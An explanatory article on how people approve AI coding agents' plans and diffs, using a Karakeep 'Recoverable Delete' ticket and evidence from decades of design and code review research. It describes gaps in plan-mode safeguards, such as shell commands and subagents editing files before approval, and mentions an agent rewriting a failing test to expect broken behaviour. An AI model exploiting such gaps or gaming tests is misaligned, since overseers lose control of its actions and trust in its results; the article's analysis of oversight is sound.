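# What Plan Approval for AI Agents Can and Cannot Catch, Judged by the Evidence on Code Review

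## What a reviewer of an AI coding agent is asked to approve

Plan approval is a way of supervising AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. The agent first writes a plan of what it intends to do, then a person reads it and decides whether the agent may go ahead. The practice is most common in programming, where Anthropic, Cursor, Google, OpenAI and xAI all offer coding agents that can work this way.

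A person who approves an AI coding agent's plan has read a description of work the agent has not yet done. Some of the agent's mistakes are already in the plan, such as misunderstanding the request or proposing to change the wrong part of the program. Other mistakes arise only when the agent turns the plan into code, so even a careful reader of the plan could not find them. The value of plan approval depends on what share of an agent's errors appear in the plan and how well people spot them there.

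A program consists of text files, often thousands of them, which together make up the codebase. A request for work usually arrives as a ticket, a short note on what should change. A diff is a software-generated list of the exact lines added, removed or altered in a change to the code. To get a diff into the shared codebase, its author opens a pull request, which submits the changes for colleagues to review first. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. For an app that stores bookmarks, a test might delete a bookmark, search for its title, and fail if the title still turns up.

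### The Recoverable Delete ticket

Karakeep is an app for saving links, notes and images and finding them again by search. People who use it as a long-term memory have a lot to lose from a mistaken click on "delete". The ticket "Recoverable Delete", which Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, gave to developers in a study of plan review, therefore calls for a Trash:

- Deleting a bookmark moves it to Trash and does not remove it at once. Programmers call this soft deletion: the record stays in the database with a mark on it.
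- A user can restore a bookmark with its lists, tags and favourite state intact.
- A user can permanently delete a bookmark from Trash.
- Trashed bookmarks do not appear in the main grid, in tag or list views, or in search.
- A Trash page offers both actions, and a quick undo follows each deletion.
- Automatic cleanup of old trashed bookmarks is optional.

The ticket also excludes some features, including a Trash for anything other than bookmarks and a cleanup interval that users can set. It ends with an acceptance criterion, which is a condition set in advance for deciding whether the work is done. The criterion is that a bookmark in the Trash must stay intact and recoverable until it is permanently deleted, and must not appear in normal browsing or search.

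An agent might answer with a plan like this one (a constructed example, much shorter than a real plan):

1. Add a `deletedAt` date to every bookmark record. An empty date means the bookmark is live.
2. Change "delete" so that it fills in the date and keeps the record, and show an Undo message.
3. Leave bookmarks with a date out of the grid, tag views, list views and search.
4. Add a Trash page with "restore" and "delete permanently". Restoring empties the date and leaves lists, tags and favourite state alone.
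5. Erase bookmarks after 30 days in Trash. Write tests for deletion, restoration and cleanup.

And these are a few lines of a diff that would carry out parts of the plan (also constructed, with plain-English labels in place of file names):

```diff
  Deleting a bookmark
- await db.delete(bookmarks).where(eq(bookmarks.id, id));
+ await db.update(bookmarks)
+   .set({ deletedAt: new Date() })
+   .where(eq(bookmarks.id, id));

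  Listing bookmarks in the grid
- .where(eq(bookmarks.userId, userId))
+ .where(and(eq(bookmarks.userId, userId), isNull(bookmarks.deletedAt)))

  Daily cleanup
+ const cutoff = subDays(new Date(), 30);
+ await db.delete(bookmarks).where(lt(bookmarks.deletedAt, cutoff));
```

The change removes the lines marked with a minus sign and adds those marked with a plus sign. Under "Deleting a bookmark", the old code erased the record, and the new code writes the current date into it. The grid now lists only bookmarks whose date is empty. The cleanup calculates the date 30 days ago and erases everything trashed before then, using `lt` to mean "less than".

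The ticket makes cleanup optional and gives no retention period, so the agent chose 30 days on the user's behalf. A reviewer who would keep deleted bookmarks for a year can object to that half-line of the plan before the agent turns it into code.

### How plan mode works

In plan mode, an agent may read and investigate but not change anything until a person accepts its plan. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent asks clarifying questions, researches the codebase and writes a plan, which the person reviews and edits before clicking to start the build. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in much the same way.

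To ask for a plan, a person presses Shift+Tab or types `/plan` before a request. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, the agent then reads files, runs shell commands to explore, and writes a plan. (The shell is a text interface that people and programs use to give a computer commands.) For the Karakeep ticket, exploring would mean finding every place where the app fetches bookmarks, since a deleted bookmark could reappear in any of them.

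Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineers, recommends a plan that lists the files to change, the order of the work and the tests that will verify it. The lesson's sample plan also lists one risk, which is that a neighbouring system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the new page must store answers and reuse them. The engineer then asks what the change could break, which step is the riskiest and which options the agent decided against. By the time the plan is finished, an engineer who has never seen the conversation should be able to build the change from the plan alone.

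Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, examined the instructions that Claude Code gave its model for planning in December 2025. Claude Code told the model to include only its recommended approach in the final plan and to leave out the alternatives. It also told the model to make the plan concise enough to scan quickly but detailed enough to execute. These instructions are sensible for a document that a busy person has to read, but the reviewer sees only one proposal and has to ask what else was possible.

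When the plan is ready, Claude Code shows it with a menu. The person can send the agent back to planning with a note on what to change, or open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. To approve the plan, they either start the work in auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions for them, or choose to review each edit themselves. The person therefore decides at the menu both whether the plan is acceptable and how closely anyone will watch the work. They can approve the plan by accident, because Shift+Tab leaves plan mode during planning but approves the plan once the menu is open. The approval screen in xAI's *Plan Mode* lets a reviewer comment on a single line of the plan, and it opens even when the plan is empty.

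After approval, the agent edits the files, runs any tests the plan includes, and reports what it did. An optional setting in Claude Code adds a menu choice that approves the plan and clears the conversation that led to it. The agent then starts from the text of the plan and, unless it looks again, no longer has anything it learned while planning but did not write down.

Products have differed in how firmly they enforce the ban on changes, and enforcement has varied from month to month. Ronacher found that Claude Code's tools for writing files stayed available throughout planning. As far as Ronacher could tell, the model was held back by a prompt telling it not to make any edits, with recurring reminders. The plan was an ordinary text file, and the agent seemed to write it with the same editing tool that it was not supposed to use on anything else. Google brought plan mode to its agent Gemini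 CLI in March 2026, and *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a firmer arrangement that restricts the agent to a subset of its tools. Anthropic's documentation of November 2026 also describes a real block on edits before approval, except in terminal sessions where the user has made a "bypass permissions" mode available. Anthropic's lesson for engineers leaves out this exception.

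The shell is harder to close off, because a command can write or delete a file without going through the editing tool. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates*, lists a bug, fixed by Anthropic on 16 July 2026, that let plan mode run commands such as `touch`, which can create a file, and `rm`, which deletes one, without asking for approval. For the next few versions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, most sessions asked the user about every command outside a fixed read-only set. By default, the classifier now reviews these commands instead. xAI warns that its plan mode guards the editing tools but not the shell, and that it does not stop edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent can launch. A reviewer who assumes that nothing has changed while a plan awaits approval is therefore usually right, but the safeguard has known gaps.

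### Plans, single actions and finished diffs

Coding agents also put other things in front of people for approval, and a "yes" means something different each time.

An agent that needs permission stops before a single action, such as running a command or editing a file, and shows the reviewer a prompt. In its Manual mode, Claude Code does this before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. OpenAI's *Codex* has an approval policy that controls when the agent must stop, and a sandbox that limits what it can access. The prompt contains the action, such as the full text of a command. For file edits, Anthropic restored an option in May 2026 to open the proposed change as a diff in a connected code editor. The prompt doesn't show what the agent will do later. Someone who approves the Karakeep edit that fills in `deletedAt` can check every detail of that edit, but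 cannot know whether the agent will later deal with the search function.

Fewer people now see these prompts, because by November 2026 Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in VS Code started in auto mode unless the user or organisation had chosen otherwise. Anthropic says the classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request, target infrastructure it does not recognise, or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. These criteria concern authority and danger, so they do not cover a mistaken comparison in an edit that is within the request and made to the right file. Anthropic also cautions that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety". A person who approves a plan and chooses auto mode is likely to have nothing more to check until the work is finished.

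The finished diff contains every line the agent changed, and in a pull request it usually comes with a description and test results. It is the only one of these objects that lets a reviewer check the complete code. However, it doesn't show what the agent left out. If the agent forgot to hide trashed bookmarks from the tag view, the reviewer would have to know that a tag view exists to notice the omission. The third line of the constructed plan would help here because it names the tag views. Anthropic's lesson recommends storing the approved plan next to the code so that whoever reviews the pull request can check the diff against it.

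A plan contains scope, decisions and an order of work, and a person can read it in minutes. In Felder and colleagues' account, the request states the desired change, the plan describes how the agent intends to make it, and the code records what the agent actually changed. Because a plan is brief, it is less precise than code. A human reader would take "Erase bookmarks after 30 days in Trash" as a complete instruction, but dozens of different pieces of code would fit it, and not all of them would be correct.

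### Kinds of error and the detection rate

Research on software review separates defects by their effect. A functional defect makes software behave wrongly. If the agent writes `gt`, "greater than", where the cleanup code above has `lt`, the app will erase whatever its users threw away in the past month, which the Trash should keep. An evolvability defect leaves behaviour intact but makes the code harder to understand or change. If the agent writes the number 30 separately in the cleanup code and in the Trash page's countdown, everything works until somebody changes the period to 60 days in only one of the two places.

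The detection rate is the share of the errors in a piece of work that a review finds. A reviewer who finds three of the twelve errors in a diff has a detection rate of 25 per cent. In everyday work nobody knows the total number of errors, so researchers often plant errors themselves and count how many the reviewers find.

With plan approval, the detection rate also depends on which errors are counted. Suppose the Karakeep plan contains four errors and the agent adds eight more while writing the code. A reviewer who finds all four errors in the plan has caught 100 per cent of the plan's errors, but a third of the agent's total.

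## Three views on where people should check an agent's work

Nobody who supervises coding agents has time to read everything closely, so developers must choose what to check. Some put most of their effort into the plan and read the code lightly. Others trust only the finished code. Still others doubt that people can keep up with either, and want tests and AI reviewers to do most of the checking. Several prominent advocates have changed their position within a year, and several sell tools that suit their views.

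### Putting the effort into the plan

In the summer of 2025, Dex Horthy, who runs the developer-tools company HumanLayer, had a colleague who used AI to produce 2,000-line pull requests every few days. Horthy decided he could not keep reading them all carefully. *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (Horthy, 2025) recommends a workflow in which the agent first researches the codebase and writes up how the relevant parts work, then writes a plan, and only then writes code. People concentrate on reviewing the research and the plan. Horthy's team needed about eight weeks to get used to this, and he still read the tests carefully.

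His main argument is that early mistakes multiply. A bad line in a plan can lead to hundreds of bad lines of code, and a mistake in the research, such as a wrong belief about where a feature is located, can lead to thousands. If the Karakeep plan had told the agent to move deleted bookmarks into a separate table instead of marking them with a date, the agent would have had to build restoration, cleanup and the Trash page around that table. A reviewer could fix this in the plan by changing one sentence, but if they objected only after seeing the diff, most of the work would have to be redone.

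Plans are also shorter than code. Horthy could not read 2,000 lines of code a day, but he could read 200 lines of a well-written plan. He thinks the most important job of code review is to keep a team in agreement about how the code is changing and why. The huge pull requests had made him lose touch with what his own product was, and he found that plans kept the team informed with far less reading.

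Horthy tried the method on BAML, a programming language whose 300,000-line codebase was new to him. He had the agent plan a bug fix twice, with and without research. He thought both plans would have worked, but that the researched one fixed the bug in a better place. A maintainer had approved the resulting pull request by the next morning. An attempt to remove some dependencies from the software library parquet-java failed after seven hours. The research had not traced the dependencies far enough, and two engineers working closely with the agent built on the resulting wrong assumption. Horthy concluded that such work probably needs somebody who knows the codebase well. These are one team's experiences, and he published them on the day HumanLayer launched a product for this way of working.

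Other developers have arrived at similar habits. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise their usual coding agents. Each developer thought aloud while working for about 40 minutes on a task from one of their own projects, then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers then looked for the same activities in 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, which contained 12,912 comments.

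Some developers in those threads did much of their supervising before the agent wrote any code, so that they would have less to do afterwards. One reported that a good plan let agents run for days without interruption. Another said the whole job could run in a single pass if the architecture and testing plan were tight enough. Planning also taught the developers about their own projects, and one said it had solved many problems before any code existed.

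The developers put a lot of work into these plans:

- Some told the agent to interview them until it had no questions left.
- Some had one AI model write the plan and a different one criticise it, and let the two go back and forth until they agreed.
- Many wrote down limits as well as goals, such as which files the agent could touch and what it must not rewrite.
- One recommended a single line that defines when the work is done, for example that a certain test passes and nothing outside a certain file has changed.

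Park and colleagues did not measure whether any of this led to better software or saved time, and they leave the effect of planning on later correction to future research. They also chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, which probably favours people with strong opinions on how to supervise. Even in these threads, planning had not replaced reviewing the results. In the first 30 threads they coded, the researchers marked 204 passages about planning and 366 about reviewing finished work.

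Anthropic teaches engineers to review the design before the agent writes any code, "when changing course is still a matter of editing a document". It contrasts this with the older habit of showing reviewers a finished diff, when rework is already slow. The engineer approves routine plans, and a technical lead or architect approves those the organisation considers riskier. Anthropic suggests that teams track how many changes they can accept from the agent's first attempt and how often the final diff matches the plan, but it gives no results for either measure.

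### Reading the code

One developer whom Park and colleagues observed did not think people could rely this heavily on a plan. The developer said that a plan never captures everything a person wants, because some of it gets compressed and the agent guesses at other parts. The guesses become visible only when the work is finished.

A plan is also a forecast, which the agent makes before it has run into the real difficulties. Suppose the Karakeep agent starts work and discovers that search keeps its own copy of every bookmark, without a deletion date. The agent can remove the copy when a user deletes the bookmark and rebuild it on restoration, or it can add the date to the copy. The person who approved "leave bookmarks with a date out of search" has approved neither solution. Either could contain a mistake, and only the diff shows which one the agent chose.

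Horthy came to distrust detailed plans. In *Closing the gap* (2026), a podcast episode from Qodo, which sells AI code review, he said that in August 2025 his team was telling people to write good specifications and stop reading the code. The team followed its own advice for about five months. By then the code was so hard to work in that they replaced almost the whole product, and his co-founder spent about two weeks typing every character by hand to get the foundations right.

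The plans people had been reviewing ran to about a thousand lines and listed each file to change and the order of the changes. The code still differed from the plan by about 20 per cent. Sometimes the plan was vague or wrong, and sometimes the agent hit a type error, meaning that one part of the program supplied a different kind of data than another part required. Reviewers therefore had to read the code as well as the plan. Horthy now advises people to "just read the code" if a specification would take as long to read.

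Horthy still uses document review, however. For a 2,000-line change, his team writes about 200 lines on the intended architecture and the main decisions. Horthy nearly always sends his document to his chief technology officer, because he would rather have a colleague criticise a short document than code he has already polished and become attached to. The aim is for most pull requests to need less than 5 per cent rework. Qodo's summary of the episode presents this as a reduction from 50 per cent to under 5, but Horthy described it in the conversation as a goal. His 20 per cent figure also sounds like an estimate from memory.

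In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Addy Osmani, an engineer who writes about programming with agents, says that reviewers could decide whether to trust a colleague's change by checking the reasoning of someone who understood the code. He says an agent reasons too, but its reasoning usually disappears once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose of the change from the code. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

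A good plan would supply some of the missing reasoning, and Osmani wants every agent's pull request to include a statement of its purpose. But Osmani also asks for test output and proof that somebody ran the code, which cannot exist until the agent has done the work. Some faults also arise only then. An agent may break the program's behaviour, see a test fail, and rewrite the test to expect the broken behaviour. Every test then passes, and the approved plan would not reveal the problem. Osmani therefore tells reviewers to read changes to the tests even more carefully than the code.

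Osmani's other reason is responsibility. A company cannot hold a model responsible when software fails, so the person who merges a change (adds it to the shared codebase) has to answer for it and needs to know what the code does. But Osmani writes that the idea that a human reads every line "is over", because agents produce too much code. He recommends reading closely where a fault would do serious harm and sampling the rest.

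Dietert, an engineer who builds agents at Mercury Technologies, takes a stricter view. In the slides for the talk *Slop is a Skill Issue*, Dietert argues that 300 lines of a plan are easier to read than thousands of lines of code, and that good plans are "nearly enough". But two slides later Dietert asks the audience, in capital letters, to please read the code, and repeats the request at the end of the talk.

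### Letting machines check first and calling people in for risk

Plan reviewers and code readers both assume that a person will read something properly. Ankit Jain, whose company Aviator makes tools for software teams, thinks this was often untrue even when people wrote all the code. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, he says that pull requests wait for days at every engineering organisation he has talked to, and that reviewers skim them or approve them without a real look. He calls this their "dirty secret". Agents have greatly increased the number of pull requests waiting for review.

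Many developers share this worry. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. An AI model labelled the arguments in the sample and attached a quotation to each label. The researchers then worked out by hand what practitioners believe about cause and effect in code review, such as how a heavier load affects how carefully people review. They did not test these beliefs. The sample also over-represents early adopters and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of the texts.

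The most common starting point in this collection is that agents can produce code faster than people can review it. A team's capacity to review grows with its size, while each developer's agents can multiply the amount of code. One writer says that an engineer who reviews 200 AI-generated pull requests in a sprint, a work period of a few weeks, is skimming them. Others describe exhaustion. One developer felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after twice as long writing code.

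Practitioners also think AI-written code is deceptive because it is tidy and follows the usual conventions, so its faults look like correct code and reviewers relax and approve it faster. Often nobody can explain why the code is the way it is. If these accounts are right, telling people to read more will not help much, because they read less carefully the more they have to read.

It is less clear how far people have stopped reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues studied public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to nearly the level for human-written ones, about 14 per cent, by early 2026. But in 40 per cent of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5 per cent for human-written ones.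 Osmani cites contrary figures from the software vendor Faros AI, which found 31 per cent more unreviewed merges as teams adopted AI. Both trends could be real, because Faros AI studied company teams rather than public projects.

People who want machines to check first still want code to be checked. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed coding agents closely on his blog, says that developers must be able to verify confidently that an agent made the right change. Reading every line is one way to do this, but Willison argues that it has never been the most effective. In October 2026 he quoted an article by Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang on how the Claude Code team reviews code. They consider "did a human read the code?" a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong with a change, and which check, automated or human, is the right one to catch it. For a mistaken comparison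 in the Karakeep cleanup code, that might be a test that creates one bookmark trashed yesterday and another trashed 31 days ago, runs the cleanup, and checks which one survives.

Anthropic has organised much of its own work this way. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that an agent in the Claude Code team's chat system now lands 65 per cent of the team's product-engineering pull requests. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a service that uses a group of agents to look for bugs in each pull request. Anthropic runs it on nearly all of its own pull requests, and the share that received substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent. The increase shows that far more code now gets a serious review, but a comment does not always identify a fault, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because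 it sells the service. A person still gives the approval. Anthropic teaches that once every change has been through the same automated checks, people should judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

Agarwal and colleagues marked practitioners as openly divided on only a few questions, and one is whether AI reviewers are good enough. Some cite a figure that CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, catches 82 per cent of planted bugs. Others say that such tools catch style problems but miss faults like race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Osmani recommends AI reviewers but worries about relying on them alone to check agents' work, since related models tend to miss the same things and then confidently agree. AI reviewers also judge the code they are given and rarely notice a requirement that nobody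 wrote down. In one comparison that Osmani cites, an engineer ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests, and 93 per cent of the places they flagged were flagged by only one of the four. This is a good reason to use more than one reviewer and to doubt that any single one finds most of the faults.

A common proposal in Agarwal and colleagues' collection is to sort changes by risk. A person approves anything that touches security, logins or core data, and ordinary changes go through automated checks alone. Supporters say this speeds up most of the work, whereas sending every change to a person slows all of it down. The approach depends on sorting the changes correctly. The Karakeep cleanup is only three lines long but permanently erases users' data, so a system that judged risk by size would leave it to automated checks alone.

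Developers' preferences fit a selective approach fairly well. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had been programming for at least eight years, before building an agent that adjusts how often it consults its user. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the codebase, a danger that many writers in Agarwal and colleagues' collection also see in checking results without reading code.

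The survey is too small to show what developers in general want, and a preference for milestones does little to show which of the three positions is right. Finishing the plan is an obvious milestone, so some of the 11 may have been asking for plan approval. The answers are clearer evidence against constant interruption, such as a permission prompt for every edit.

The plan can also matter more when machines check the code. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who now works alone, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans, lets 20 to 30 agents work from them for hours, and has built an automated gate that checks the code before it merges. Osmani thinks programming may be heading this way, but warns teams with many users and old codebases against copying Chen's approach. Jain has moved in a similar direction, writing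 in the follow-up *I said code review was dead* that teams can skip the old kind of review only if they have replaced it with "something better upstream", and that the tools for this are not ready.

### What the disagreement depends on

Most of these people would accept a short plan, good tests and a careful reading of dangerous code. They disagree about where a person should spend the next hour of checking, and the answer depends on five factual questions.

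1. What a plan shows. Horthy's argument about multiplying mistakes works only for mistakes that are already in the plan. It does not cover slips that the agent makes while coding, such as the reversed comparison in the cleanup code.

2. Whether reviewers notice the errors that are there. Supporters of plan review expect people to give 200 lines the attention that they cannot give to 2,000. But if tidy code makes reviewers relax, a tidy plan may do so too, and the two engineers who worked on parquet-java missed a wrong assumption even though they were paying close attention.

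3. Whether the agent keeps to the plan. Approval is worth less if the code regularly comes out a fifth different, as Horthy remembers, and less still if nobody compares the two afterwards.

4. What people catch when they read a diff. Osmani expects a careful reader to find important faults, at least in small changes to risky parts of a program. Jain expects most reviewers to skim. If Jain is right about ordinary working conditions, an hour spent on better tests would do more good than an hour spent reading.

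5. Whether early correction saves work. Editing a sentence is obviously cheaper than rewriting a feature by hand. An agent may be able to rewrite the feature in minutes, however, while a person still has to spend time reading and arguing with the plan. The saving then depends on how often the plan contains a mistake that would have been expensive to fix later.

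## What reviewers have found in design documents and in code

In the 1970s, programmers on large projects often wrote a detailed design and reviewed it with colleagues before writing the code. Several researchers have since recorded which errors people found in the design, which they found in the code, and which appeared only in testing. Their records are the closest long-running evidence on reviewing both an agent's plan and its diff.

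### Fagan's inspections

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a method that hundreds of programmers had tried over three years. The team first inspects and corrects the design, which must be detailed enough for each statement to become three to ten instructions of code. The team then writes the code and inspects it once it compiles (the computer can translate it into a runnable program), before anybody tests it.

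A typical team has four members: the designer, the programmer who will write the code, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from another project, who runs the inspection. They work through five steps:

1. Overview. The designer introduces the work to the others. Code inspections skip this step.
2. Preparation. Each member studies the design alone, with a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
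3. Inspection. The programmer explains to the group how they will turn the design into code, and covers every branch of the logic at least once. The others speak up when they see an error. The moderator writes it down, and the group moves on without looking for a solution.
4. Rework. The designer or programmer corrects the errors.
5. Follow-up. The moderator makes sure that every correction is in place. If more than 5 per cent of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

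Fagan's inspections are slow. For the design of systems software, such as an operating system, his rates are 100 lines an hour in preparation and 130 in the meeting. Meetings should stop after two hours because teams find fewer errors after that. At these rates, a thousand lines take four people about 100 hours of combined work, including the corrections.

Fagan gave inspectors one checklist for designs and another for code. The design checklist has many questions about things that may be missing, such as a default value that the program never checks. The code checklist includes a question about whether each condition is the right way round, which might help an inspector catch the reversed comparison in the Karakeep cleanup. Reading code can also expose a mistake in the design. In one of Fagan's sample reports, the inspectors of a program that processes names noticed that the design did not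 allow for a full stop in a surname.

Fagan's most impressive figures come from a small COBOL program that two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna in 1975. It had 4,439 lines, not counting comments. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand lines, and unit tests, which check the parts of a program separately, found another 8 per thousand. Nobody found any more in acceptance testing or in the first six months of use, so the inspections had caught 82 per cent of all known errors. About half of the errors found by inspection were faults of logic, and in most of those something was missing rather than wrong. A Karakeep plan that left out search would have this kind of fault.

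One small program cannot give a general detection rate. In a case from systems programming, the two inspections together found about two thirds of the errors that came up during development, so each alone found less than that. The Aetna figure also combines both inspections, and Fagan does not say how many of the errors came from the design. The figure leaves out any error that nobody had noticed after six months. The program may also have been easy to inspect, since Aetna's team inspected it at four to six times Fagan's rates for systems software.

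Fagan himself warned that IBM's results were not representative of every situation. In its 1977 manual, *Inspections in Application Development*, IBM told each site to judge for itself how useful inspections were.

### Design reviews and code reviews of the same programs

To work out what each review catches, researchers need records of when people made each error and when they found it. The Personal Software Process, a training method for programmers, produces these records. Participants write a series of small programs and log every defect. In the later exercises, they review their own design before coding and their own code before compiling.

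In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of these records, with 371 and 246 programs. Participants who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. Reading speed made a significant difference even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for the programmers' ability.

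Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, had already compared faster and slower reviews in similar records, separately for the programming languages C and C++. For a design review, Paulk calculated the speed from the length of the finished program. The average detection rates were:

| Review | Faster than 200 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour or slower |
|---|---|---|
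| Designs, C | 48% | 67% |
| Designs, C++ | 50% | 57% |
| Code, C | 42% | 52% |
| Code, C++ | 44% | 53% |

The difference for C++ designs could be due to chance. Speed is also a poor predictor of how any single review will go. Paulk combined it with the programmer's ability, the size of the program and the time spent on designing or coding. Together these explained 2 to 5 per cent of the variation between design reviews and 8 to 10 per cent of the variation between code reviews. Many reviews found all of the defects or none of them, which happens easily when a program is small and has few defects.

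Designs are not necessarily easier to check than code, even though the figures are two thirds for designs and half for code. A code reviewer has to find both coding slips and the design mistakes that the earlier review missed. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (Vallespir and Nichols, 2016) separated the two, using the records of 92 engineers from courses between 2005 and 2010. It looked at the last three programs, when the participants had learned the whole method. Design reviews found 53 per cent of the design mistakes. Code reviews found 62 per cent of the coding mistakes but only 9 per cent of the design mistakes, and about a quarter of the design mistakes survived until unit testing.

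The 9 per cent slightly understates how well code review worked, because the engineers had already removed 63 per cent of the design mistakes by then. The code reviews found about a quarter of the design mistakes that were left. They found roughly 53 per cent of all the design and coding mistakes present at that point, which agrees well with Kemerer and Paulk's "more than half".

All these rates are somewhat too high, because unit tests do not find every remaining defect and nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. Vallespir and Nichols therefore assumed that the tests find half of what reaches them, and recalculated what would happen to 100 typical defects:

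| Stage | Design mistakes found | Coding mistakes found |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | 20.0 | – |
| Writing the code | 3.6 | 0 |
| Code review | 3.3 | 27.1 |
| Compiling | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Unit test | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Still in the program | 9.6 | 9.3 |

On this estimate, the design review catches 20 of the 100 defects. Even a perfect design review would catch only 47, because the other 53 do not exist yet. The code review catches 30 more, but only about 3 of the 23 design mistakes still in the program.

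This suggests that people who skim a plan, expecting to catch its mistakes in the diff, may miss them. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because the engineers were reviewing their own work. They had already overlooked these design mistakes once, so these were probably the hardest to see, and another reviewer might have found more of them.

Paulk's records from a team of five programmers suggest that a team can find many more of the defects in a design than the programmer who wrote it. Each programmer reviewed their own designs, and the team also inspected them. The self-reviews found on average 0 to 21 per cent of the defects present at the time, depending on the programmer, and the team inspections found 60 to 86 per cent. This was despite the team exceeding the recommended speed in every inspection, while the programmers kept to it in nearly all of their self-reviews. But this was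 a pilot project with only 15 modules and changing requirements, and the team skipped the design inspection for four of the modules. The results for code were erratic, with averages for the team inspections ranging from 0 to 100 per cent.

Paulk also examined 162 code inspections from a long-running project that maintained a highly reliable system. The faster inspections found 72 per cent of the defects and the slower ones found 61 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance. Slow reading seems to help people who review their own small programs, but Paulk's evidence does not show that it helps an experienced team.

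### What code reviewers find

Lighter forms of code review have largely replaced formal inspection. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) surveys 139 papers on the newer practice. Colleagues read small changes in a software tool when it suits them, without a meeting. They look for defects and also for ways to improve the code.

Most of what reviewers find falls under the second purpose. Siy and Votta, in *Does the Modern Code Inspection Have Value?* (2001), analysed the issues reviewers raised in a code inspection experiment. Sixty per cent were evolvability defects, which had little or nothing to do with how the program behaved when it ran, so neither later testing nor use could have revealed them.

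*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 defects from industrial reviews and 371 from student reviews. Three quarters were evolvability defects. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) found a similar ratio among more than 1,400 changes that two open-source projects had made to code under review. Researchers also attribute the 75 per cent figure to Siy and Votta. It is compatible with their 60 per cent if about a fifth of the issues in the experiment were false alarms, since 60 is three quarters of the remaining 80.

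These studies report what share of the defects found were functional, which doesn't show what share of the functional defects reviewers missed. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 defects in the Karakeep diff, of which 15 make the code harder to change (evolvability defects) and 5 make it misbehave (functional defects). Evolvability defects make up 75 per cent of those found, whether the diff contained 6 functional defects or 50. But the reviewer would have found 5 of the 6 in the first case and only 5 of the 50 in the second. To calculate the detection rate, researchers also have to know how many functional defects the reviewer missed.

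Davila and Nunes also cite a study in which 54 to 56 per cent of reviews missed bugs. This is not a detection rate either, because a review that finds nine bugs and overlooks one still counts as having missed bugs.

Reviewers expect to find more bugs than they do. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird asked developers and managers at Microsoft why they reviewed code. The main reason was to find defects. But when Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by subject, fewer were about defects than these answers suggested, and more were about improving the code. Reviews also helped people learn from each other and keep up with their team's work.

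The developers' main difficulty was understanding the change and the reasons for it, which is also Osmani's complaint about agents' code.

### Reviewers, procedures and defects after release

Some inspections find far more defects than others. In an experiment with 11 experienced developers, changes in procedure made no significant difference to how well teams detected defects, although Fagan's emphasis on roles and steps suggests that procedure explains the variation. The researchers varied the number of reviewers on a team, the number of teams, and whether the author had to repair the defects from one inspection before a second team started. Some combinations made the inspections take much longer.

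Porter, Siy and colleagues then looked for other explanations and found that the reviewers, the author and the particular piece of code accounted for much more of the variation than how the inspection was organised. They concluded that teams should improve their techniques for finding defects rather than their procedures.

Every team in the experiment carried out some form of inspection, so the experiment could not show what happens when people inspect casually or not at all. Its result therefore does not establish that only expertise matters, as is sometimes claimed. Fagan had compared inspections with walk-throughs, meetings in which the author leads colleagues through the work without fixed roles or checklists. In later testing, the inspected software had 38 per cent fewer errors per thousand lines. Having a procedure may therefore matter more than its details, though Fagan compared only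 one sample of each.

If reviews prevent faults, code that gets more attention from reviewers should have fewer defects after release. McIntosh and colleagues had reported such links. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated their analysis on the original data from Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and then on data from Google's browser Chrome. They measured, among other things, how many people reviewed each component, how long they discussed the changes, and how often they reviewed more than 200 lines an hour.

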